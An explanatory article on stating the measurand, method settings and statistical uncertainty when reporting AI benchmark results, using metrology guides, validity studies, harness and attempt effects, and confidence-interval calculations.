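# Stating method and uncertainty in evaluations of AI systems, and when qualitative evidence can replace numbers

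## What it means to declare a measurement

An evaluation of an AI system is a planned test that yields evidence for a claim about the system, such as that it can repair faulty software or that it refuses to help with a crime. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers run these tests before and after a release, and the public usually sees only a score. A typical claim is "the old version scored 83%, the new one 87%". That sentence alone cannot support the conclusion most readers will draw, which is that the new version is better. They may be right, but they can't tell without knowing what the evaluators measured, how they measured it, and how far off either number might be.

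Most evaluations of language models follow the same steps. Evaluators collect a set of test items, which are single questions or tasks, such as a bug to repair in a piece of code. Software called the harness, or scaffold, presents each item to the model, supplies any tools and memory the test allows, and collects the answer. A grader then decides whether the answer counts as a success. The grader can be a person, a program that executes the code, or another language model. A run is one pass through all the items under one fixed set-up, and the score is usually the share of items that the grader accepted. A version is one fixed state of the system being tested. It consists of the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and the instructions, tools and settings the developer serves it with. If a developer rewrites the standing instructions, the result is a new version even if the weights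 stay the same.

Someone who has only the two percentages does not know how many items the test had. On 100 items the gain is four items, which can easily come from luck; on 5,000 it is 200 items, which hardly can. Nor can the reader tell:

- whether each version had one attempt at an item or the best of several;
- whether both versions had the same harness and the same token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write on one task before the harness stops it;
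- whether the same grader marked both sets of answers;
- whether the evaluators tested the old version again or copied its 83% from an earlier report;
- whether "new version" means new weights or only new instructions.

A different answer to any one of these could account for four points.

In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman write that many evaluations of AI systems "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurements are valid. Their post appeared on the research blog of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Keller and colleagues add that some presentations of results on benchmarks, the standard sets of items used to compare models, omit error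 bars. Many comparisons between systems ignore uncertainty, and reports from developers and researchers often lack details that readers need to judge them. The post gives no counts, so it can't show how widespread these problems are, but it does show that the US government's measurement institute regards good practice in reporting AI evaluations as an open question.

The field to which the post turns for methods is metrology, the science of measurement.

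### Measurand, error and uncertainty

As late as 1977, the international committee that oversees weights and measures noted that laboratories had no agreed way of expressing uncertainty. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories. Almost all of the 21 that replied wanted a common procedure, but they disagreed about which one to adopt. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), made up of the BIPM and seven other international organisations, now maintains the guide that eventually resulted. The guide's core text is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), which metrologists call the GUM, short for *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*.

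According to JCGM, a measurement begins with specifying the measurand, the quantity someone intends to measure, in as much detail as the desired accuracy requires. The guide's example is a steel bar about one metre long. Measuring its length to the nearest millimetre requires no further detail, but measuring it to the nearest micrometre requires specifying a temperature and a pressure, and perhaps how the bar rests on its supports, because its length varies with these conditions. A metre of steel grows by about ten micrometres with each degree of warming.

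The same is true of test scores. "The share of programming tasks solved" is precise enough to distinguish a system that solves 10% of them from one that solves 90%, but too loose for a gap of four points. The share solved at the first attempt and the share solved in the best of five attempts can easily differ by more than that, and so can scores under a small and a large token budget. An incomplete definition of the measurand is a source of uncertainty in JCGM's account, sometimes a large one.

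What people measure may also differ from what they meant to measure. In its entry for *measurand*, the third edition of JCGM's vocabulary gives the example of a steel rod measured in a room at 23 °C when the intended quantity is its length at 20 °C, so the reading needs a correction. The same problem can arise in evaluations of AI systems. Suppose that server faults interrupt 8 of 400 tasks and the harness records those tasks as failures. The evaluators wanted the share of tasks that the version can solve, and their score may be up to two percentage points below it.

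Error is the difference between a result and the true value. Nobody can know it exactly without knowing the true value, which would make the measurement unnecessary. An evaluator can, however, state the uncertainty. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), an introduction to the suite of guides, defines uncertainty as the doubt about the true value that remains after the measurement. Error can be small while uncertainty is large, and the reverse. An evaluator who tests 20 items may get the true share of correct answers by luck, but would still have to report a wide range of possible values. Another evaluator may test 5,000 items with a grader that accepts wrong answers, and report a narrow range around a number that is ten points too high.

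The second case is the dangerous one. As JCGM points out, an effect that nobody has recognised cannot be included in the stated uncertainty, although it still contributes to the error. The guide lists ten possible sources of uncertainty, and variation between repeated observations is only one of them. Others include a sample that does not represent the measurand, assumptions built into the method, and the personal bias of whoever reads the instrument (in an AI evaluation, the grader).

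Since any result is only an estimate, JCGM holds that it is "complete only when accompanied by a statement of the uncertainty". Without some indication of quality, people cannot compare results with one another or with a reference value, and people quote 83% next to 87% in order to compare them. However, JCGM's entry for *measurement result* in the same vocabulary allows a single number where the uncertainty is negligible for the purpose at hand. A rise from 2% to 95% on several hundred tasks might qualify if readers only want to know whether the system improved, but a rise of four points on a test of unknown size does not.

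The GUM mainly concerns physical quantities that have an essentially unique value, such as a length or a voltage. A language model that draws its answers partly at random, however, may solve a task today and fail it tomorrow. Where a phenomenon appears only as a spread of values, JCGM treats the quantities that describe the spread as the measurands. For a language model, the average success rate is an obvious candidate. The 2023 introduction also counts computational processes as measurement and extends the term to the properties of virtual objects.

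JCGM also describes measurement as a comparison with a measurement standard, through which a result traces back to a unit such as the metre. This part transfers badly to AI evaluation, because programming skill has no such standard or unit. A percentage of tasks solved is meaningful only in relation to those tasks and the conditions under which the system attempted them, so an evaluator has to describe both more fully than a surveyor describes a tape measure.

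### The three parts of a declaration

Following metrological practice, a declaration is the part of an evaluation report that states the measurand, the method and the uncertainty. JCGM asks anyone who reports a result to define the measurand in full, describe the methods used to obtain the result and its uncertainty, and list every component of the uncertainty and say how they obtained each one. Other people should be able to repeat the calculation.

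Here is the opening claim again, with invented details that turn it into a declared measurement:

> The measurand is the share of a pool of 10,000 Python bug-repair tasks that each version solves at its first attempt. The evaluators drew 400 tasks at random from the pool and ran both versions on them in the same week and the same harness, with a command line, no internet access and a budget of 200,000 tokens (word fragments) per task. An attempt counted as a success if the repaired program passed tests that the model could not see. The old version solved 332 tasks (83%) and the new one 348 (87%). The new version solved 36 tasks that the old one failed, and failed 20 that the old one solved. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 7.6 points. The interval covers chance variation from drawing the tasks and from making only one attempt at each. The evaluators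 also read 50 accepted repairs from each version and judged 2 in each set to be wrong, so both scores may be about 3 points too high, which they have not corrected for.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose ranges would contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. This interval lies just above zero, so luck is a poor explanation for the whole gain, but the true gain could well be one point or seven. The wrong repairs affect the two scores more than the gap between them if the grader is equally lenient towards both versions. Two bad repairs in fifty are weak evidence that it is, and the reported figures allow a sceptical reader to make that objection.

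JCGM suggests that anyone drafting such a statement ask whether they have given enough information that the result "can be updated in the future". Suppose that a year later someone finds faulty tests in ten of the 400 tasks. Marking those ten tasks again can move either score by at most 2.5 points. A reader can work out that limit from the specimen but not from the bare claim.

### Data, reproducibility and validity

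Declaring a measurement means stating how it was made, including which attempts counted and which settings applied. A laboratory that puts every transcript of a test online has not declared a measurement if readers have to guess these details. A laboratory can, however, declare a measurement in full while keeping the tasks secret. Evaluators have a good reason to do this, because tasks on the public web can end up in the next model's training data.

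A result is reproducible if other people can repeat the test and get a compatible answer. A good declaration tells them what to repeat, but they may still fail for reasons unrelated to the report, such as the developer having withdrawn the old version or the harness being private. A result can also be reproducible without a declaration, as when a script returns 87% on every run but nobody can say what the 87% is a percentage of.

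Validity concerns the step from the measurand to the construct, the general property that people take a test to show. Keller and colleagues give the example of claims about a system's mathematical reasoning, which often rest on its accuracy on a benchmark of maths problems. The accuracy is the measurand and belongs in the declaration. Stating it carefully does not establish whether it is good evidence of reasoning.

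A fully declared measurement can therefore still be a bad one. The example above would read the same if every task came from one small software project, or if all 10,000 tasks and their solutions had been on the web before the developer trained the new model, so that it could recall repairs instead of working them out. In either case, "the new version is better at programming" would be a weak claim, however narrow the interval. Critics would at least know from the declaration that the tasks were Python repairs from a particular pool, and they could ask where the pool came from.

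The specimen's evidence is quantitative, meaning it consists of counts, rates and other values on a scale. Qualitative evidence consists of words or categories, such as an analyst's account of how an AI agent got round a restriction. It becomes structured when it comes from a stated procedure that others can check. ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft of the fourth edition, still classifies ordered grades such as low, medium and high as quantities. A new chapter covers categories without an order, replacing "measurement" with "examination" and including the term "examination uncertainty".

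## Stating what was measured and how

When evaluators test a model on 400 Python bugs, they measure the share it can repair because repairs can be counted. The people who commission the test want to know whether the model is good at programming. The report therefore has to name both the construct (programming ability) and the measurand (the share of those bugs repaired).

### From the construct to the measurand

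Construct validity is how well a score supports conclusions about the construct it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for properties such as personality, which nobody can check directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models by splitting each benchmark into a phenomenon (the paper's word for the construct), a task, a metric, and the claim that the benchmark's makers draw from the result. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the stored one.

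Any of these steps can go wrong. GSM8K also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model that reasons well but multiplies badly loses points. The makers gave their own model a calculator for this reason, so scores with and without a calculator measure different things. Models also do markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the original problems were in their training data. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, but they have reservations about extending its results to logical reasoning in general.

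A systematic review of language model benchmarks used GSM8K as a worked example. The review started with 46,114 articles published up to 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, narrowed these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

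| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| A definition of the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the benchmark is a valid measure of it | 53.4% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Random sampling of items, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing scores | 16.0% |

About five articles in six compared models without calculating whether the differences could be due to chance. The figure for definitions looks better than it is, because 47.8% of the definitions concerned contested phenomena such as harmlessness, which another group could reasonably have defined differently and built a different test for.

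Reporting these percentages with decimals overstates their precision. Only 46 articles were coded by two reviewers, whose agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The review also leaves out benchmarks that developers release without peer review, so it describes academic practice up to 2024 better than current practice at companies.

Another way to check validity is to compare benchmarks with one another. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept it claims to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. Benchmarks for the same concept should rank the models similarly, and benchmarks for different concepts should agree less. Safety benchmarks with the same label often produced only weakly related rankings. Capability benchmarks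 tended to agree too closely across concepts. For example, the ranking from a reasoning benchmark often matched one from a knowledge benchmark as closely as it matched one from another reasoning benchmark.

BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups, is presented as a test of bias, but its ranking of models by accuracy is closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. A model might pick a wrong option because of poor reasoning rather than bias. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so a developer could report less bias in a new version that has only become better at reasoning. However, correlations alone can't establish what BBQ measures. The labels are broad, and two benchmarks may disagree because they use different but equally defensible definitions of "bias".

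Evaluators can keep their claims closer to what a score measures by describing the test items in detail. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and a model has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that all 500 issues come from twelve projects, nearly half of them from the web framework Django. The benchmark's annotators thought that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for about 90% of the issues. Half date from 2020 or earlier, and all the code is public, so models have very likely seen it in training. The score is much better described as "the share of small, clearly described bugs fixed in well-known Python projects" than as "skill at software engineering". The declaration should include that description and state whether the score concerns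 only these 500 issues (what NIST calls benchmark accuracy) or a wider population of similar ones (generalized accuracy).

### Model or system, best case or ordinary use

Most people use a language model through a product that adds its own instructions, moderation and tools, while evaluators usually use an API, an interface for programmers that leaves most of these out. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant. They ran 401 questions from BBQ and SafetyBench, another multiple-choice test, on the ChatGPT website and through the API, with and without web search, three times each.

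The two routes differed in accuracy by only two or three percentage points. Web search lowered accuracy by up to eight points, and on one benchmark it changed which route was more accurate. In some conditions, as many as 21% of the questions got different answers across the three runs. The study covers one model, logged-out users and multiple-choice questions, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to other systems. Still, "the safety score of GPT-5.3 Instant" could refer to any of four quantities in this study, and an evaluator has to say which one they mean.

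A second distinction is between the best performance evaluators can get from a system and its performance in ordinary use. Elicitation is the work of getting that best performance, such as trying different prompts, adding tools or allowing more attempts. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a power station's network needs an estimate of what a determined user could get out of it, and a low score after little elicitation is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. A company choosing an assistant for its call centre needs to know how it will perform with the company's own settings, and a high score after months of elicitation is little help in predicting that.

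Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, can differ widely depending on the harness. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

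In ARC Prize's view, the two harnesses measure different things. One measures how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the other measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. OpenAI prefers the second kind. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once the harness retained its reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but its preference is also reasonable. ChatGPT and its coding product Codex use these settings, so the higher score may be closer to what customers get. A neutral harness allows a fair comparison between developers, but it may not match how anyone actually uses the model.

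### One attempt, any of five, all five

The number of attempts can change a score substantially. Suppose that a system makes *k* independent attempts at each task, and that each attempt has a chance *p* = 60% of success.

- With one attempt, the score is *p*, or 60%.
- If any of *k* attempts may succeed, the score is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For five attempts this is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%.
- If all *k* attempts must succeed, the score is *p*^*k*. For five attempts this is 0.6⁵, or 8%.

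Researchers often call the second quantity pass@k and the third pass^k. All three figures describe the same system correctly. The 99% matters to somebody who can recognise a success, such as a programmer who can test each suggestion or an attacker who needs only one attempt to work. The 8% matters to an airline whose agent has to handle the same kind of refund correctly five times in a row.

The formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and a system that has just failed a task is more likely than average to fail it again, because the failure suggests the task is hard. The table shows three invented systems whose scores on a single attempt are indistinguishable.

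| System | One attempt | Any of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 60% of the time on every task | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| Succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks, 30% on the other half | 60% | 92% | 30% |
| Always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If *p* varies from task to task, the score for succeeding in any of *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* over the tasks, and the score for succeeding in all *k* is the average of *p*^*k*. Differences in difficulty always bring both scores closer to the score for one attempt. Attempts can also affect each other or share a cause of failure. An agent may carry notes from its first attempt into the second, and a server fault may spoil all five runs in the same hour. Evaluators therefore can't calculate the any-of-*k* and all-*k* scores from a single run. They have to repeat the attempts, count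 the successes, and report whether the harness cleared the system's memory between attempts.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes an example from OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering. If the attempts did not influence each other, Astra's success rate on a single attempt could be anything from 70%, if all the tasks were equally hard for it, to 99.2%, if it always solved the same tasks and never solved the rest.

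The pattern of failures matters to users. The owner of the third system in the table can find out which tasks it fails and avoid using it for them, whereas the first system may fail at any task. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this argument for repeated runs. The comment responds to draft guidance on automated tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. The draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement.

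In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are systems that use tools and take a series of actions. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks and ran every task five times. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The other was a set of 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. For each task, they calculated (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of the five runs that succeeded. They call the average over all tasks outcome consistency. A task that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, and a task that succeeds in two or three of the five runs gets 0.04. Outcome consistency doesn't measure success, so an agent that fails every task every time also gets 1.

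The number of runs also affects this measure. A system with a 60% chance of success on every task would have a consistency of 0.04 with unlimited runs. With only five runs per task, it would average about 0.23, because small samples are often lopsided by chance. A consistency score from five runs is therefore not comparable with one from twenty.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency with robustness (whether the agent copes with rephrased instructions, tool faults and changed data formats) and predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results). The combined score improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any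 on GAIA. They excluded safety violations from the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% would still score well.

Two benchmarks, each with a single harness, are a narrow basis for a claim about a whole industry. Other researchers might weight the components differently, but the paper includes the formulas, so they can. Readers spotted a mistake in the consistency calculation in an earlier version of the paper.

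### The settings that change a score

The number of attempts is one of several settings that a report needs to declare. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, notes that agent rankings and deployment decisions vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the runtime and the judge. The table below lists what a declaration needs to contain for each of ten settings. Several organisations have published reporting templates with similar lists.

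| Setting | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model snapshot | The exact identifier and date of the model, and its level of reasoning effort |
| Prompt | The full text, including standing instructions and the required format of the answer |
| Temperature | The value, or a note that users of this model cannot set it |
| Harness | Its name, its version, any changes to it, and what it discards when a conversation grows long |
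| Tools | Every tool, and whether the model had internet access |
| Token budget | The limit per task, which tokens count towards it, and what happens when the model reaches it |
| Attempts | The number per task and the rule that turns them into a score |
| Service provider | The company that ran the model, the interface, and the treatment of errors and time-outs |
| Grader | The test code, or the judge and its instructions, with any check of its verdicts |
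| Excluded items | How many, which ones and why |

**Model snapshot.** A report needs to identify the model snapshot as well as the product, because a developer can put new weights behind an old name. Encarnación and colleagues used an API model whose identifier ends in "latest", and they collected all their responses within a week to limit the risk that the model would change. Such a change could affect results by any amount, since the evaluator may be testing a different model. Even with fixed weights, many models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort, 62.7% at the maximum, and 35.2% with reasoning switched off, twice its score at low effort. In the Provider Adapter harness, the reasoning setting hardly mattered, and every score was between 96.7% and 99.9%. Testing one setting therefore shows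 its effect only in combination with the other settings used.

**Prompt and temperature.** Temperature is a number that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, published the most useful evidence on both settings in *Why benchmarking is hard*, a newsletter article that represents its authors' views. The article examines GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. It is among the simplest benchmarks to run, yet four popular software libraries each give the model a different prompt. Their default temperatures also vary between 0, 0.5 and 1, and only some add a standing instruction.

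In the article's tests, average GPQA-Diamond scores for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures. On 198 questions, that gap is about twelve answers. It was not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the test was repeated without any changes. A reader should therefore not make much of a six-point gap between two reports on this benchmark, whatever caused it. The result doesn't show that prompts matter on GPQA-Diamond.

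Prompts matter more for agents. Rabanser and colleagues gave each agent five paraphrases of every instruction, and performance dropped much more for some models than for others. They also found that setting the temperature to zero does not make runs identical. The remaining variation comes from sources such as rounding in the hardware's arithmetic and the number of other requests the server is handling. Users usually can't set the temperature of models that reason before answering, and this should be stated in the declaration.

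On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. Epoch AI calls the choice of harness the largest influence of any choice in benchmark setup. In 2025, Brand and Denain reported similar effects in earlier models. Claude 3.7 went from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom harness, and GPT-4o from 23% to 33.2% with a different one. They measured DeepSeek's R1-0528 at 33%, while DeepSeek reported 57.6%. Part of the reason is that some models often failed to call the tools in Brand and Denain's harness correctly, and each such run counted as a failure.

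The choice of harness can still change a strong model's score substantially, although the Epoch AI article says that weaker models depend on the harness more. In the ARC-AGI-3 results, it changed the score of one of the strongest models of 2026 by 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and by 80 at low effort. SWE-bench Verified now has little room for such large shifts. The top eight models on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a September 2026 leaderboard that runs all its listed models in one harness, score between 93.4% and 97%.

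**Tools and environment.** Web search lowered GPT-5.3 Instant's score by up to eight points in the ChatGPT study. It can also inflate a score, because an agent may find the benchmark's answers online. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some tests can also fail because of the operating system or Python version. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists the configuration of the sandbox, the sealed environment in which an agent works, among the extra considerations for evaluating agents.

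A token budget that is too small makes a model fail tasks it could have solved. The open model gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond, and some companies that host it allow fewer. The same limit can affect two models differently. On the Vals AI leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 used about 1.09 million tokens per task and GPT-5.6 Sol used about 512,000, and their scores were within a point of each other. A budget of 800,000 would probably cut off many of Opus's attempts and few of Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute has studied how results depend on the budget.

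**Service provider.** Several companies may host the same open model, and Epoch AI found that results differed between them for every open model it tested. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that, on Epoch AI's chart, GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA-Diamond at some providers and below 40% at others. Some providers rejected requests because there were too many, and others returned empty or truncated answers. One never received the instruction about how hard gpt-oss should reason, so the model did equally well at all three levels.

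Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if errors persisted after three retries. It does not do this for its own leaderboard, so the spread is wider than a careful evaluator would publish. An evaluator who overlooked the errors could still publish the low figure, and this risk is highest for new models because providers take time to fix their faults. The choice of interface affects scores even when the provider is the model's developer. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer API, and MiniMax reports a difference of 23 points on τ-bench.

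**Grader.** Grading errors can raise or lower a score. For benchmarks like GPQA-Diamond, the grader is a few lines of code that look for a letter in the answer, and it may miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. Software tests are stricter, but a repair can pass them without being right. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers of open-source projects review repairs by five models that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them, as METR reports in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), where "PRs" are proposed changes to a project's code. OpenAI also found tests so specific that correct repairs fail them. In τ-bench, independent researchers found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong reference answers. The agents in the Princeton study were clearly more accurate on the 26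 sound tasks than on the full set.

Evaluators who use a language model as the grader have to identify it as precisely as they identify the model under test, because the choice of grader can noticeably change the score. The same applies to the model that plays the customer in benchmarks like τ-bench.

**Excluded items.** OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. Leaving out 23 problems could raise a score by at most 4.6 points, from 95.4% to 100%, if a model solved all 477 and would have failed the rest. Epoch AI leaves out 16 problems that do not run reliably on its machines and gives the corresponding limit, 3.2 points. It says the real effect is likely to be far smaller, because models had already solved 11 of the 16 elsewhere. Excluding refusals also affects scores. Encarnación and colleagues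 left them out of their accuracy figures and reported them separately. If a model refuses 10 questions out of 100 and gets 72 of the rest right, its accuracy is 80% by this rule and 72% if refusals count as failures.

### Whether an outsider could repeat the run

A report can't list every setting, down to the type of processor and the order of the questions. A practical way to test whether a description is sufficient is to ask a competent outsider whether they could repeat the run from it. If they couldn't, they should at least be able to say which unstated choice might have changed the result, and by roughly how much.

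Outside groups have reproduced developers' reported scores. According to Epoch AI, developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond match independent results even though the prompts differ. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, did this on a harder test. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how staff checked their set-up by reproducing the figures OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 with the Codex harness, and documents the hardware they used.

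When repeating an evaluation is expensive, a good description of it can serve much of the same purpose. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists the tools, the omitted problems and the token limits, and gives access to the full prompt. Its dated change log records a major upgrade of the harness, environments and token limits in February 2026, after which scores rose significantly. Readers can therefore tell that an Epoch AI score from 2025 came from the old set-up. Despite this documentation, the page labels the benchmark itself "Flawed".

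The invented bug-repair comparison, 83% for the old version against 87% for the new one on 400 tasks, leaves out part of the method. It doesn't state the level of reasoning effort, and a developer may well change the default between versions. It also doesn't state how the harness treated server errors. The gap is 16 tasks, so counting 16 interrupted runs of the old version as failures could produce all of it.

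## Uncertainty from a limited sample

An evaluator who has recorded every setting of a run still has only one set of questions and, usually, one answer to each. Another set of similar questions would have produced a slightly different score, and a second run on the same questions might have too. The score is an estimate, so statistical methods can show how far off it is likely to be.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out these methods for people who test language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary collection of similar questions. The evaluator uses the questions drawn to estimate the average score over the whole collection. Real benchmarks rarely fit this description, and few of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any random sampling. For a hand-picked benchmark, the calculations below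 show how much the score would vary by chance if the same number of questions had been drawn at random, which is a useful minimum for the score's uncertainty.

### From a score to an interval

Suppose that a model would answer a share *p* of the whole collection correctly. Each answer counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the average is *p*. The variance is the average squared distance from that average. A right answer is 1 − *p* away from it and a wrong answer is *p* away, which gives

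*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

If the questions are independent draws, the variance of a score on *n* of them is this amount divided by *n*. The standard error is the square root:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Evaluators don't know *p*, so they use the observed share instead. For 83 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is √(0.83 × 0.17/100), or 3.8 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The old version in the bug-repair example also scored 83%, but on 400 tasks (332 solved), so its standard error is 1.9 points.

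When *n* is large, the central limit theorem implies that scores from repeated samples form roughly a bell curve around the true value, with about 95% of them within 1.96 standard errors of it. The simplest 95% confidence interval is therefore the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a score of 83 out of 100, the interval is 75.6% to 90.4%.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute uses the same score as an example in the AAIMES Network post *What information should AI evaluators share?*, but gives the interval as 74% to 89%. The post does not name a method, though the figures match a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927.

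The two intervals differ because the standard error depends on the true share, and the simple formula calculates it as if the true share were exactly 83%. Wilson's method instead keeps every value of *p* that is compatible with the observed score, using the standard error that belongs to that value. If the true share were 74.5%, the standard error would be 4.4 points, and a score of 83% would be 1.96 standard errors too high. If it were 89.1%, the standard error would be 3.1 points, and 83% would be 1.96 standard errors too low. These are the two ends of the interval. In general, with *p̂* for the observed share and *z* = 1.96, they are

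[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The 95% means that if the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true share. It does not mean that the true share has a 95% probability of lying between 74% and 89%, although *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that people often read confidence intervals that way. Calculating that probability requires a Bayesian method, which starts from an assumption about which values were plausible before the test.

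A second set of similar questions would have its own sampling error, so its score would fall inside the first set's interval only about five times in six. The Canadian post is therefore slightly wrong to describe the interval as the range of scores to expect from another such set. The interval also doesn't account for grader errors, and checking whether a rival's 87% is really better takes a separate calculation.

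### These questions or questions like these

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) explains how to calculate the uncertainty of benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the benchmark, and of generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on similar questions. The best estimate of both is usually the same number, but the uncertainty intervals differ.

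The reason is that a score varies for two separate reasons. A model finds some questions easier than others, so its score depends on which questions the evaluator happened to draw. It may also answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed and only the variation between runs matters. For generalized accuracy, both matter. If *xᵢ* is the model's chance of answering question *i* correctly and the evaluator runs each of *n* questions *K* times, the variance of the score as an estimate of generalized accuracy is

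[Var(*xᵢ*) + average of *xᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*)/*K*] / *n*.

The variance for benchmark accuracy leaves out Var(*xᵢ*).

The table shows how much this can matter for the three invented systems that each solve 60% of tasks at the first attempt. It gives their standard errors, in percentage points, for a test with 100 tasks.

| System | Benchmark accuracy, one run | Benchmark accuracy, five runs | Generalized accuracy, one run | Generalized accuracy, five runs |
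|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 60% of the time on every task | 4.9 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks, 30% on the other half | 3.9 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest | 0 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

With one run, the usual formula gives an uncertainty of 4.9 points for all three systems. That is correct for generalized accuracy, but too large for the benchmark accuracy of the second and third systems. The third system would get the same score on the same tasks every time, but its score on 100 new tasks could easily be five points higher or lower.

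Repeated runs reduce only the variation within questions, so they help a lot when a model's answers to the same question vary widely and don't help when they never vary. Miller gives an example where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two answers per question instead of one reduce the variance of the generalized score by a third, four answers reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Reducing it further requires more questions. Evaluators also need repeated runs to measure how much of the variation is within questions.

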